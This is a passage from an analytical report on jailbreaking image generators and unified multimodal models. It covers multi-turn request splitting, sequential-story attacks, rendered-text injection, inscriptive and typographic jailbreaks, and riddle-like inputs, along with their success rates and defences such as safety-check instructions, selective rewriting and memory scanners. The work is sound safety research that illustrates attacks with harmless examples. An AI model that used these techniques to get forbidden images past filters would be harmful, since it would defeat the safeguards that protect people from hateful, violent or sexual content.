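| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 17.4% |

The figures are attack success rates. Spreading the request over four turns raised the rate against the two commercial systems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but lowered it on all eight open models that could handle both versions. Three of those eight are in the table.

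The likely reason is that the open models had few safeguards to get past. Lee and colleagues note that such models generate pictures whether or not the request is safe, so dividing the request gains the attacker nothing, and each edit is another chance for the model to lose part of the scene. OmniGen2 probably scored 17.4% because it edits poorly, not because it is safer in conversation. On the commercial systems, editing can also lose parts of the scene, but dividing the request got more requests past the safeguards, and this second effect was larger. The net gain was modest, at five and ten percentage points.

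If this is right, spreading a request over turns should become more effective as models get better at editing. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) used APIs to test five recent Google and OpenAI models that retain earlier pictures as well as earlier instructions. Zhao and colleagues had described chat memory as a feature of chat websites that APIs lacked, so the vulnerability has since spread to developers' own applications.

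In this study, the harm comes from a series of pictures rather than from any single one. A harmless example would be if someone wanted to falsely accuse a mayor of stealing a cake. The first picture shows the mayor next to a cake, and the second shows him wiping crumbs from his chin beside an empty plate. Each picture shows an ordinary scene, and a viewer has to see both to infer the theft.

Leng and colleagues wrote 55 such stories with hateful meanings, each two to five pictures long, and varied the language and visual style. They ran 4,950 sessions. A session failed if the model didn't produce every picture, with one retry allowed for each refusal. Only 2.2% to 6.2% of sessions failed, depending on the model, and some of those failures may have been technical faults.

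Human annotators found the hateful meaning in 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed stories. With failed sessions included, the attack success rate was about 79% to 94%. These rates are far higher than Inception's, but the task was also easier. Inception has to get one forbidden picture, containing everything the attacker has assembled, past the output filter. In a story, the output filter checks one acceptable picture at a time, so it can miss a meaning spread across several pictures, just as an input filter that checks one message at a time can miss a request spread across several messages.

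## Wording the rewriter must keep because it will be printed in the picture

A rewriter can soften most requests because the image model needs a description of the scene, not the user's exact words. The exception is rendered text, the words a user wants printed in the picture. If a café owner asks for a sign that reads "Closed on Mondays" and the rewriter changes it to "See you soon", the sign no longer tells customers when the café is closed.

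Developers therefore instruct rewriters to keep such words. Black Forest Labs advises users in its FLUX.2 guide to put them in quotation marks, and it instructs the model's rewriter to put quotation marks around all text in the picture. Tencent instructs the rewriter for its HunyuanImage-3.0 to keep any text the user specified. *PromptEnhancer* (2026), which describes a method for training rewriters, includes the same rule in the instruction used to generate its training examples. A rewriter trained on those examples will probably keep printed words even without being instructed to.

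None of these instructions includes a rule for the rewriter to remove harmful content from a new picture. Black Forest Labs' separate instruction for editing existing pictures does include a rule to keep content at the level of a PG-13 film.

Safety rules can conflict with the rule to keep printed words. Suppose a service forbids elephants, and a user asks for a railway station with a sign that reads "An elephant beside the ticket machine". The sign will be wrong if the rewriter changes the words, but keeping them leaves the forbidden subject in the revised prompt. The rewriter therefore can't just drop the forbidden word, as it could have in the negation trick against DALL·E 3.

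### How a sign changes the scene around it

Keeping the words matters more because image models often draw what the words describe as well as printing them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, a separate study from *Mind the Gap*. In one example, the prompt asks for a bus station with a large sign that reads "A brown leather suitcase by the door", and a suitcase appears in the station. The image model receives the scene and the sign's wording as one text, and the quotation marks are only a hint about which part is lettering. Li and colleagues call this effect "semantic leakage", and they call using it deliberately to get forbidden pictures "rendered-text injection".

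The leakage test split each request into a description of the scene, the words to print, and directions for printing them, so that the words could be changed without changing the rest. It used 60 harmless targets, such as a dog, a red jacket or a watercolor style, each with three phrasings and two scenes, for a total of 360 pictures per model.

A model judging the picture might report a suitcase only because it read the word on the sign. Li and colleagues therefore used text-recognition software to find the printed words, blurred them, and completely covered any that were still readable. A vision-language model then answered two questions about whether the target appeared in the rest of the picture. The researchers counted the target as leaked if the model's average score was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

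| Model | Targets that leaked at least once in six pictures | Requested words printed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 98.3% | 94.3% |
| FLUX-2-dev | 95.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 91.7% | 57.3% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 78.3% | 73.7% |
| LongCat | 71.7% | 74.0% |

The first two models are commercial and the other four are open. Each target had six chances to leak, so the leakage rate for a single picture would be lower. But the judge was fairly strict. On the open models' pictures, human annotators agreed with 97% of the leaks it reported, and it found 82% of the leaks they marked.

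Li and colleagues also used a second measure, based on CLIP similarity. If t is the printed text and s is the similarity between t and a picture with its lettering masked, then

leakage = s(t, picture with t printed) − average s(t, pictures of the same scene with other words printed)

The subtraction removes any match that comes from the scene itself. A picture of a beach, for example, matches a sign about sea water whether or not the sign had any effect. The average difference was positive for all six models, between 0.052 and 0.078, which is noticeable given how close together CLIP scores usually are.

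Better lettering doesn't prevent leakage. In their clearest cases of leakage, the commercial models printed the key word normally 92% of the time and still drew its meaning. Failing to write the word may partly explain why the open models draw the object. In their clearest cases, they misspelled the key word 43% of the time and left it out 34% of the time.

As FLUX-2-dev removed noise from a picture, the scene most closely matched the meaning of the words at about step 20, while the lettering kept improving until about step 30. The model apparently used the words to compose the scene before it had finished writing them.

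### What GPT-5.4 removed and what it kept

Li and colleagues then tested whether a rewriter would stop the same effect with harmful content. Their targets fell into five categories: sexual content, violent or disturbing content, illegal activities, hateful content, and the faces of public figures. A language-model agent searched for combinations of scene and printed words that worked, with at most two attempts per target. Before each attempt, an automatic check rejected any scene description that mentioned or strongly implied the target, as even a leash would imply a dog. The check was meant to ensure that the target entered the request only through the printed words.

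OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote 120 of these prompts and 600 direct harmful prompts (120 from each of five existing test sets). Two language models classified each prompt before and after rewriting, and a prompt counted as unsafe if either model flagged it. The four open models then generated images from the rewritten prompts, and two image classifiers checked the images in the same way.

| | Direct prompts | Rendered-text prompts |
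|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts before rewriting | 100% | 98.3% |
| Unsafe prompts after rewriting | 42.7% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe pictures after rewriting | 34.5% | 52.5% |

Rewriting lowered the unsafe rate for direct prompts by 57.3 percentage points, which fits the softening seen in DALL·E 3, but lowered the rate for rendered-text prompts by only 10.8 points. After rewriting, the unsafe rate was 44.8 points higher for rendered-text prompts than for direct prompts.

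Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because the text classifiers read the whole prompt, including the words in quotation marks. If GPT-5.4 made the scene harmless but kept the harsh wording on the sign, the prompt could still count as unsafe. The 87.5% therefore mainly shows that GPT-5.4 kept the words that were supposed to be printed in the picture.

It also shows that these prompts were not well disguised. A service that ran the same two classifiers after the rewriter and blocked whatever they flagged would have stopped most of them. The experiment had no such filter. A real service might hesitate to use one because it could also block legitimate requests, such as one for a museum poster with a historical slogan.

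The pictures are better evidence of harm, since Li and colleagues masked the lettering before judging them. On all four open models, rendered-text prompts produced unsafe pictures more often than any of the five direct sets. The exact rates are uncertain, because the image classifiers labelled 33% of a sample of 560 pictures unsafe, while two human annotators labelled 38% and 53% unsafe. The classifiers agreed with each annotator about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

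Li and colleagues show examples of harmful pictures from GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 but give no success rate for either model. They reported the problem to OpenAI and Google on 24 August 2026 and had received no substantive reply by 15 September. It is unknown how strongly the newer models covered in OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* leak.

### How much depended on the search and the rewriter

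The direct prompts came from fixed collections, while the agent could revise its rendered-text prompts after seeing an earlier picture's score. That gave rendered text an advantage unrelated to the rewriter. Li and colleagues measured this advantage by repeating the test without feedback from pictures. They also tried the attack with no rewriter and with Qwen3-30B, an open language model, in place of GPT-5.4. These are the average shares of unsafe pictures from rendered-text prompts.

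| Rewriter | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.4% | not tested |

Without the search, rendered-text prompts rewritten by GPT-5.4 produced unsafe pictures 37.9% of the time. That is 3.4 points above the average for direct prompts and below the 39.0% for the most successful direct set. Most of the original 18-point difference therefore seems to come from the search. An attacker can search too, but a fair comparison would have allowed the same search for direct prompts.

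The table also compares results with and without the rewriter, a comparison missing from studies of DALL·E 3. Adding GPT-5.4 lowered the share of unsafe pictures from rendered-text injection by 22 percentage points with search and 24 without, although the text classifiers still rated most of the prompts unsafe.

Qwen3-30B had the opposite effect. Given the same instruction, it raised the share of unsafe pictures by about six percentage points, with increases on all four image models. The effect is modest, but it shows that a rewriter can make this attack more effective.

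One reason may be that rewriters copy the meaning of the printed words into the scene. Given the bus station and its sign, a rewriter might add a brown suitcase to the description of the waiting area. The image model would then draw the suitcase as part of the scene, even if it treated the sign purely as lettering. Li and colleagues found words from the requested text outside the quotation marks in 77.5% of the prompts revised by Qwen3-30B and 67.5% of those revised by GPT-5.4.

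This count is crude because a shared word may have nothing to do with the harm. The two percentages are also too close to explain the 28-point difference in unsafe pictures. GPT-5.4 probably toned down more of what it copied, or made other parts of the prompt milder.

For FLUX-2-dev and LongCat, "none" in the row with no rewriter may mean no additional rewriter, because Li and colleagues list both models as having a rewriter in their released software and ran all the models with default settings. This is unlikely to change the conclusion, since the same pattern appeared on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, for which a rewriter is only a recommended extra.

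### What the rewriting instruction left out

The instruction that Li and colleagues gave both rewriters, adapted from the one for FLUX-2-dev, limits the conclusion more seriously. They told the rewriters to preserve the objects, scene, style, composition, actions, medium, mood and details of the request. They never told them to remove harmful content, so whatever GPT-5.4 removed, it removed because of its training and despite being told to preserve the request.

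Black Forest Labs gives its own rewriter an explicit rule about text, but the adapted instruction leaves this out too. GPT-5.4 apparently kept the printed words because they were details of the request, or because it had learned that people want quotations left alone. A stricter rule about preserving text could have made the result worse.

A service that uses its rewriter for safety, as DALL·E 3 did, would write a different instruction. It could require the rewriter to refuse harmful lettering, or to state that the rest of the scene must not show what the sign describes. Li and colleagues tried a similar instruction, telling Qwen3-30B to ignore the meaning of the printed words, but 72.5% of the pictures were still unsafe. They did not try it with GPT-5.4, which had responded to harmful content much better.

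We can also infer little from the experiment about OpenAI's hosted rewriter, although both involve OpenAI language models. OpenAI describes that rewriter but doesn't give its instruction. The results are good evidence that a rewriter designed only for picture quality fails to block this attack, but not that one with well-written safety rules would also fail.

### When the printed words are the harm

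In rendered-text injection, the attacker supplies the words and the harm appears in the scene. *Reading Between the Pixels*, released in April 2026, describes a different attack, which it calls an inscriptive jailbreak. The scene is harmless but contains harmful text, such as an office whiteboard showing instructions for a fraud. The image system composes this text rather than copying it from the attacker's prompt.

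Suppose a service forbids cake recipes. A user asks for a photograph of a baking school, with the day's lesson written in full on the whiteboard. The request contains no recipe, and the picture shows an ordinary classroom. But the system has to fill the whiteboard, and it may have learned enough about baking to write out a complete recipe.

Getting forbidden text into a picture is harder in one respect than getting a forbidden scene. A slightly wrong picture of a cake still shows a cake, but a recipe with half its words garbled is useless. The attack therefore depends on image models that can print long passages clearly, which older models could not do.

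The attack uses a language model to prepare the request in three steps. The model chooses an innocent setting, then the surfaces there that would naturally carry writing, and finally the kind of text to put on them. A vision-language model examines the resulting picture and can suggest up to two rounds of changes. To evaluate each picture, GPT-4o first transcribed the printed text, then judged whether it was harmful and relevant to the original request. GPT-4o agreed with a panel of three people in 92.5% of the cases they checked.

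Across seven image models and two sets of requests, the attack succeeded 65.6% of the time, compared with 26.5% for direct requests. None of the other attacks averaged much above 35% on either set. The attack's success rate ranged from 42% on GPT Image 1 to 91% on HunyuanImage-3.0. The rounds of feedback helped, but the first version of the prompt already worked on 52% of requests to Google's Nano Banana Pro and 59% of those to Qwen-Image.

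GPT-4o did not test whether the printed instructions would work. A confidently worded but wrong recipe could count as a success, so the success rates may overstate how much useful information an attacker would get.

### Asking for text and asking for a picture of text

In *TY=>0*, released in July, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied the same danger with an attack called TYPO. They first tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, a Google model that can answer in text or with a picture. They sent it each of 400 harmful requests twice, asking once for text and once for an image containing only text. In all eight categories of harm, the model complied more often when asked for an image, by 43.8 percentage points on average.

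The comparison suggests that the model's safety training carries over poorly from written answers to pictures of writing, but the two prompts may not have been equivalent. The image prompt called for a picture containing "only" the text that followed, which was the request itself. If the request were "how to bake a cake", the model could comply by printing those five words. The text prompt was more likely to lead to a recipe or a refusal. Some of the 43.8 points may therefore come from pictures that repeat a harmful question without answering it.

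Results from Xie and colleagues' main experiment add to this doubt, because they suggest that a model that agrees to draw a picture of text may not print anything dangerous. An attempt succeeded only if GPT-5 gave the picture at least 4 out of 5 for severe and usable content. Direct requests never succeeded on GPT-Image-2. They succeeded in 12–15% of attempts on Nano Banana Pro, another Google model, and did best on Seedream 5.0 Lite, at 29–34%.

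TYPO was far more effective, succeeding on 91–97% of requests across four commercial models in about three rounds on average. It uses a language model to reword the request and choose a kind of document to show it in, then tries new combinations based on how earlier pictures scored. AutoDAN-Turbo, a chatbot attack that also learns from its failures, reached about 81% but took about 13 rounds. The multi-turn attack Inception succeeded only about a quarter of the time. AutoDAN-Turbo did well even though it wasn't designed for pictures, so much of TYPO's strength may come from repeated attempts guided by a judge.

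A filter can look for this kind of harm by reading the text in the picture. Xie and colleagues combined text-recognition software with Llama Guard, a language model that classifies unsafe text, and only 9% of TYPO's pictures with ordinary lettering got past this filter. Up to 81% got past it when TYPO used layouts that people can read but the software often can't.

### Which component writes the words

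Both studies treat the image system as a single unit between an input filter and an output filter, and neither compares results with the rewriter on and off. *Reading Between the Pixels* attributes the harmful wording to the image model's own knowledge of language, but in some systems the rewriter may have written it.

Black Forest Labs' instruction shows how this could happen. The FLUX.2 rewriter must supply exact wording for any object that would normally carry text, such as a sign, label or screen, because the image model otherwise prints gibberish. If a user asks for a whiteboard with the day's baking lesson, the rewriter is supposed to write the lesson. A longer version of Tencent's instruction for HunyuanImage-3.0 similarly requires the rewriter to specify all the text in a design before drawing starts. HunyuanImage-3.0 also had the highest success rate in the inscriptive study. The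 instruction may not explain that result, since the model also prints text well and it is unclear whether the researchers used the instruction.

A filter on the revised prompt can catch the harmful recipe if the rewriter composes it, but if the image model does, only a filter that reads the finished picture can, because the text first appears there. Researchers could tell which model composed the recipe by checking whether the revised prompt already contains the words on the whiteboard.

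## Multimodal models that interpret and draw in one system

Checking the revised prompt for the recipe works only if the service writes a revised prompt. A unified multimodal model may never write one, because the same system processes text and images and generates the picture. Some of these models produce a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces words. Others use the noise-removal process of earlier image models or combine the two methods.

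If a user asks for a birthday cake for a girl turning eight, a rewriter would probably put "eight candles" in the revised prompt, where a filter could check it. A unified model can draw the eight candles without writing the number anywhere. It can also rewrite the request itself. Bagel, an open unified model from ByteDance, comes with a planning prompt that makes it elaborate a request in text before it draws.

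### Which services still write a revised prompt

OpenAI's Responses API still produced a revised prompt in November 2026. The company's newest image models add a second stage of interpretation. GPT-Image-2.6 plans a picture before rendering it, and developers can set the amount of planning to low, medium or high, with high as the default.

In its guide to GPT-Image-2.6, OpenAI requests a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship, without specifying the trophy, uniforms or lettering. With low planning, the trophy has a crown and a large banner is in front of the team. With high planning, the banner is in the stands. OpenAI shows only one picture per setting, so chance may explain some of the differences. A rewriter would make the same kinds of choices in text, but the developer can't read them here because GPT-Image-2.6 doesn't support summaries of its reasoning.

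The planning also happens when a developer calls the image model directly through the Image API. OpenAI's reference page for that API, *Images*, lists a field for a revised prompt, but the field is optional, so its listing is weak evidence that current image models fill it.

The rewriter for FLUX.2 is optional. Google has moved from Imagen to Gemini models, but that doesn't show whether a Gemini model writes a description for its own use before drawing.

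### Why unified models rarely refuse to draw

A rewriter can refuse a request because it answers in text, but some unified models lose that ability when they switch to drawing. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent 390 harmful picture requests to open unified models, which refused none of them. Peng and colleagues attribute the refusal failure to the separate path these models use to generate pictures, which they say makes refusal structurally difficult.

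A unified model may also lose the safety training of the language model it was built on, so developers can't assume it will behave as safely. Bagel and another open model, Tar-7B, both build on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Peng and colleagues sent 630 harmful requests for text, the original model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of them, Tar-7B to 25.7% and Bagel to 46.3%. They also found that the original model assigned a probability of 94.2% to words that begin a refusal, compared with 17.3% for Tar-7B and almost zero for Bagel.

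Commercial systems do block picture requests, but apparently by other means. Lee and colleagues distinguished refusals written by the model from refusals by the surrounding system, which returns an error or nothing. GPT-5 wrote most of its refusals itself when asked for text, but when it and Gemini 2.5 were asked for pictures, every refusal came from the surrounding system.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were also less safe with pictures than with text. GPT-5's attack success rate was 26.4% for a picture requested in a single prompt and 6.2% for a text answer, while Gemini 2.5's rates were 44.0% and 36.4%. The picture and text requests covered different subjects, which may explain some of the gap. Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. For the open model Janus-Pro, Lee and colleagues report a rate of 64.1%, while Peng and colleagues report 19.7%.

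### Whether better understanding makes pictures less safe

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five unified models (Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U) with two diffusion models, which draw by removing noise (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version). They turned off all external safeguards and requested ten pictures from each model for each of 1,184 harmful prompts, 82,880 pictures in total. A prompt's unsafe score for a model was the share of its ten pictures that OpenAI's Moderation API flagged.

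The unified models generally scored higher than the diffusion models. On 30 long, detailed prompts, Janus Pro averaged 0.613 and TokenFlow, the lowest of the five unified models, averaged 0.300. The diffusion models scored 0.280 and 0.200.

Leng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how well the models understand prompts. The diffusion models often responded to complicated prompts with damaged pictures, showing garbled shapes or the prompt's own words, and the classifier labeled these safe. To test this explanation, the researchers wrote harmless versions of 50 prompts with complex language from the message board 4chan. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures for 80.0% of the harmful versions and 75.5% of the harmless ones. No unified model did so for more than 5.5% of either set. Harmless wording barely reduced the damage, so the harmful words weren't its main cause.

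Damaged pictures can hide a great deal. If d is the share of pictures that are damaged, p is the share of intact pictures that are unsafe, and every damaged picture counts as safe, then

unsafe score = (1 − d) × p

With d at 80%, the score can't exceed 0.2, however harmful the intact pictures are. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.280 on the 30 long prompts, so it must have damaged fewer than 80% of its pictures there. The explanation is convincing for the 4chan prompts but less certain for the others, where Leng and colleagues didn't measure damage.

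The ranking also depends on the classifier. With the second-best classifier in Leng and colleagues' comparison, Janus scored below both diffusion models on the long prompts and on the shorter originals. That classifier agreed with human judgments on 73.5% of a sample of pictures, compared with 89.2% for the Moderation API, so its results deserve less weight. Even so, the models differ in training data as well as design, and seven models are too few to separate the effects of the two.

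A translation test clarifies the role of comprehension. When Leng and colleagues translated the 30 long prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero because their pictures were damaged or unrelated to the request. VILA-U scored 0.243, well below its English score of 0.460, which it reached even with an extra filter on its pictures. The unified models' ability to produce harmful pictures therefore only partly carried over to Chinese.

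Lee and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.53 between how well models follow picture prompts and how often they produce forbidden pictures. However, the averages in their table for this comparison give a correlation of about −0.28. The table lists only four models, too few for either figure to be strong evidence.

### What happens to a harmful prompt when the model expands it

Leng and colleagues had first suspected a different cause, that a unified model might add harmful details of its own to a vague prompt and then draw from the more harmful version. They asked the three models that could produce text in this setting to rephrase the 30 long prompts, then scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective API.

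| Text | Average toxicity | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.368 | |
| Rephrased by Bagel | 0.247 | −33% |
| Rephrased by Janus | 0.210 | −43% |
| Rephrased by Janus Pro | 0.117 | −68% |

All three models made the prompts milder on average, so Leng and colleagues rejected the idea. The result resembles the softening in DALL·E 3, although nobody had told these models to apply a safety policy.

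But a toxicity score may miss harm that a text conveys in neutral words, as it did for one of DALL·E 3's revised prompts. Janus Pro lowered the toxicity of the text the most, yet its pictures from the same 30 prompts had the highest unsafe score.

The test also used rephrasing as a stand-in for whatever the models do while drawing. Janus Pro may not rephrase anything internally when it draws, and Leng and colleagues didn't generate pictures from the rephrased prompts. They had also added detail to the prompts by hand before the models rephrased them, which left the models less to fill in. The experiment is good evidence that the three models tend to choose milder words when asked to rephrase, but weak evidence about the pictures they draw.

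In *Unsafe by Reciprocity*, Wang and Huang (2026) generated pictures from expanded prompts. They gave Bagel and Janus-Pro 2,215 prompts for sexual content from three sets and judged the pictures with three detectors, for nine measurements per model. In one condition, the model first elaborated each prompt using Bagel's planning prompt. In another, Wang and Huang told the model to make the visual details more explicit.

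| Model | Lower after ordinary planning | Higher after explicit expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Janus-Pro | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The counts compare each condition with drawing directly from the original prompt. Ordinary planning made Janus-Pro's pictures safer on every measure, and Wang and Huang found that the plans tended to be more neutral or sanitized. They describe the reduction as consistent across both models, but four of Bagel's nine rates rose slightly.

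Explicit expansion had its largest effects on one of the three prompt sets, where the share of pictures in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts rose from 12.8% to 42.3% for Bagel and from 6.6% to 25.4% for Janus-Pro. The same model can therefore soften or intensify a prompt, depending on its instructions. In a hosted service, the developer writes those instructions, but attackers may be able to change their effect through the text they submit, for example by asking for less rewriting.

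### A harmful request that the input never states

*Beyond Visual Safety* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, posted January 2026) describes an attack that combines a picture with a text. Neither states the harmful meaning, so the model has to infer it before it can draw the forbidden picture. In a harmless equivalent, a service that forbids pictures of birthday parties would be sent something like a riddle whose answer is "a birthday party", and its input filter would receive only the riddle.

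The researchers assembled 110 requests in categories that GPT-5 reliably refused, such as bloody violence and drug use, and confirmed that it refused every one when asked directly. They compared their attack with one that replaces sensitive words with neutral synonyms and with Chain-of-Jailbreak, a step-by-step editing attack. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
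|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 1.80% | 36.63% |
| Step-by-step editing | 3.60% | 54.95% |
| *Beyond Visual Safety* | 98.18% | 95.45% |

The result on GPT-5 corresponds to 108 of the 110 requests, though the paper's abstract gives 98.21%, which doesn't match any whole number out of 110. Without its optimization step, the attack still succeeded 81.82% of the time, so most of its success didn't depend on that step.

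Two language models that can interpret images judged the results and agreed on every case. Yu and colleagues report no human check, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 percentage points on GPT-5. The rates apply to these 110 requests and to the systems as they were in January 2026. The second system's label, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is doubtful because the paper gives that model a release date of 15 January 2026, although researchers were already testing Gemini 1.5 models in 2024.

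Yu and colleagues treat GPT-5 and the image model behind it as one system, so it is also unclear which of the two inferred the meaning. As with the recipe on the whiteboard, a filter on the revised prompt could have caught the hidden subject only if GPT-5 had stated it in that prompt.

### Whether the attacker and the safety check benefit equally

A model that infers intent better should also recognize disguised requests better. The results on GPT-5 partly support this. Word replacement and step-by-step editing almost always failed against GPT-5, perhaps because the model or its filters recognized the request despite the changes. But GPT-5 drew the forbidden picture in nearly every *Beyond Visual Safety* attempt, so it must have inferred enough of the meaning to draw the picture, and its safeguards didn't stop the result.

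The attacker benefits as soon as the model understands the request, whereas the service benefits only if something acts on that understanding. Let u be the probability that the model understands a disguised request well enough to draw it, and c the probability that a safeguard stops a request the model has understood. Then

attack success rate = u × (1 − c)

Suppose a model understands 40% of disguised requests and its safeguards stop 20% of those, so the attack success rate is 32%. If a better model understands 80%, its safeguards must stop 60% of the requests it understands to keep the success rate at 32%. Better understanding can also lower the success rate, but only if the share of understood requests that the safeguards stop rises fast enough.

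The evidence suggests that c doesn't rise automatically. Lee and colleagues asked models whether their own outputs were unsafe and compared the answers with those of outside judges. The leading models agreed with the judges about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. *UniSAFE* also describes cases in which a model recognized a harmful request but still produced the output. By contrast, *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) reports that unified models judged generated pictures very well on common benchmarks, and uses those judgments to make the models' later pictures safer. Some models may therefore be able to recognize harm without that ability normally affecting what they draw.

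A language model can also understand a harmful claim without refusing it. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) studied 13 cases in which an open model refused a harmful statement but endorsed the same claim when it was reworded. In 12 of these cases, they restored the refusal by replacing part of the model's internal state with the state from the original statement.

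## Defences at the rewriter, after it and on the finished image

Researchers have tested defences at the rewriter, after it and on the finished image, mostly against their own attacks. They have seldom measured how much these defences hinder people with harmless requests.

### Telling the model to think twice

The simplest defence at the rewriter is to add an instruction. Wang and colleagues tested this idea, which they call Think-Twice prompting, against their own step-by-step editing attack. One instruction told the service to describe the picture before generating it, another told it to decide whether the picture would be safe, and a third told it to do both. With each instruction, they reran 40 editing sequences that had worked on all four services. The table gives the share of attacks that then failed.

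| Added instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture | 3% | 0% | 55% | 48% |
| Decide whether it is safe | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| Do both | 93% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The combined instruction stopped 97% of the attacks on average. Wang and colleagues explain that the services' safeguards focus on the latest message and the request, but the harm is in the picture the whole conversation produces. In the museum example, the model would have to write "The museum is open" before it deleted "not", so the forbidden sentence would appear whole.

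But the description alone had almost no effect on the two OpenAI services. Their models apparently needed an instruction to judge the picture as well as describe it.

The researchers chose attacks that had already worked, so a few might have failed on a second run even without a defense. That can't explain much of the result on the OpenAI services, where nearly every attack still worked with the description-only instruction, but it may explain part of the 55% and 48% on Gemini. The sample is also so small that even 40 failures in 40 attempts are compatible with an attack that still works about 7% of the time.

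Wang and colleagues couldn't edit the services' own instructions, so they added their defensive instruction after the user's message. A developer would probably put it in the service's own instructions, where its effect could differ. They also did not adapt the attack to this defence, whereas a real attacker could add a sentence telling the model to skip the check.

They acknowledge that writing a description before every picture is inefficient. A more important drawback is that the instruction would block some harmless requests, and their results don't show how many. A service that refused everything would stop 100% of attacks, so the 97% doesn't measure how well the models distinguished harmful pictures from harmless ones.

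### Rewriting only the prompts that need it

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did measure some of these drawbacks in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*. Their system, VALOR, first checks whether a prompt needs rewriting and, if it doesn't, sends it to the image model unchanged.

Three detectors make that decision. The first looks for banned words, and the second compares the prompt's vector with those of known harmful phrases. The third looks for things that are acceptable separately but not together. It uses two lists, such as places and activities, and flags a prompt p if

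highest cos(p, place) > t and highest cos(p, activity) > t

where t is a threshold. Under a rule against birthday parties, one list might contain cakes and the other candles, and only a prompt close to both would be flagged. This is a direct defense against recombination, but it covers only the combinations that the developers thought of.

Another component of VALOR handles negation, as in a prompt for a room with no elephant. It parses the prompt's grammar to find words such as "not" or "forbidden" attached to a harmful subject. A language model then rewrites the flagged prompts, with different instructions for each kind of problem. If the image still fails a safety check, VALOR adds a phrase asking for an illustration style and generates the image again.

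With Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the image model, VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 83.2% to 99.6% on prompts from 4chan, and from 67.9% to 92.7% on a set of sexual prompts. The paper calls this the best performance of the methods compared, although another method scored 92.9% on the sexual prompts in the paper's table.

VALOR had little measured effect on harmless requests. On ordinary photo captions, it did not change the average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt. The language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt. That matters little for an image model that takes 35 seconds, but in the worst case it increased the total from 1.8 to 4.3 seconds.

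VALOR's false-alarm rate is less certain. On a test of prompts that might offend social norms, it flagged none of the harmless prompts according to one table and 6.5% according to another, although both tables appear to cover the same test and the same models.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues also tried rewriting every prompt, as DALL·E 3 did. This produced safe pictures about as often as the selective version (97.3% compared with 96.8%). The false-alarm rate was 100%, but only because every harmless prompt that is rewritten counts as a false alarm by definition. Average CLIP similarity hardly changed, though an average can hide individual failures that annoy users, such as the OpenAI logo that came back as a green coin.

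VALOR's results are weak evidence of how well it would stop the attacks in this report. It removed 98–100% of the harmful content on four sets of jailbreak prompts, but those prompts came from methods that swap words or add computer-optimized text. The tests didn't include requests split over several turns or requests to print harmful words in the image. All the image models tested were open, and the smallest of the four language models missed up to a third of the problem prompts in the negation test.

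### Checking the combined text

VALOR's detectors check one prompt at a time, so in a chat they would miss a request spread over several messages unless the service ran them on the combined text. Zhao and colleagues, who developed the multi-turn attack Inception, tested a check on combined text, which they call a memory scanner. It sits between the chat memory and the image model and runs OpenAI's moderation model on the memory's output, which may be the full list of messages, a summary or a few retrieved messages.

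The scanner closes the gap that Inception exploits, but it lowered the attack's success rate only modestly, from 32.3% to 27.7% on the VBCDE prompts and from 28.7% to 21.3% on UnsafeDiff. The attack also needed between one and two more messages on average.

This is because Inception also rewords any piece that a filter blocks. In the umbrella example, the scanner receives a list of an old woman, pigeons, a canopy and a stick. Nothing on the list is forbidden, and combining the items doesn't restore the word "umbrella", although the image model may still draw one.

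Zhao and colleagues call this breakdown irreversible, meaning that the memory can't restore the original idea from its fragments. That seems too strong. Many people would guess "umbrella" from the list, and a capable language model might too if asked what the picture would show. The moderation model only scored the text it was given. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this particular scanner is weak than that checking at this point has little value. It was also a harder test than the one for Think-Twice prompting, because Inception could reword anything the scanner blocked.

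Summarizing the text before checking it doesn't solve the problem either. In the divide-and-conquer study, more than 95% of the disguised prompts still passed the filters after the researchers summarized them. The researchers mention this result only briefly and planned a systematic study for later. The figure measures only how many prompts passed the filters, so some of the summarized prompts may no longer have produced the forbidden scene.

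The result is plausible, though, because a summary can shorten a text without interpreting it. A long description of a birthday party might become "children watch a girl lean towards a cake with eight candles". This omits details such as the wallpaper and the icing, but it still doesn't include the phrase "birthday party". A filter would do better with an answer to the question "What does this scene depict?"

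Another possible sign of an attack is that the fragments fit together badly. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

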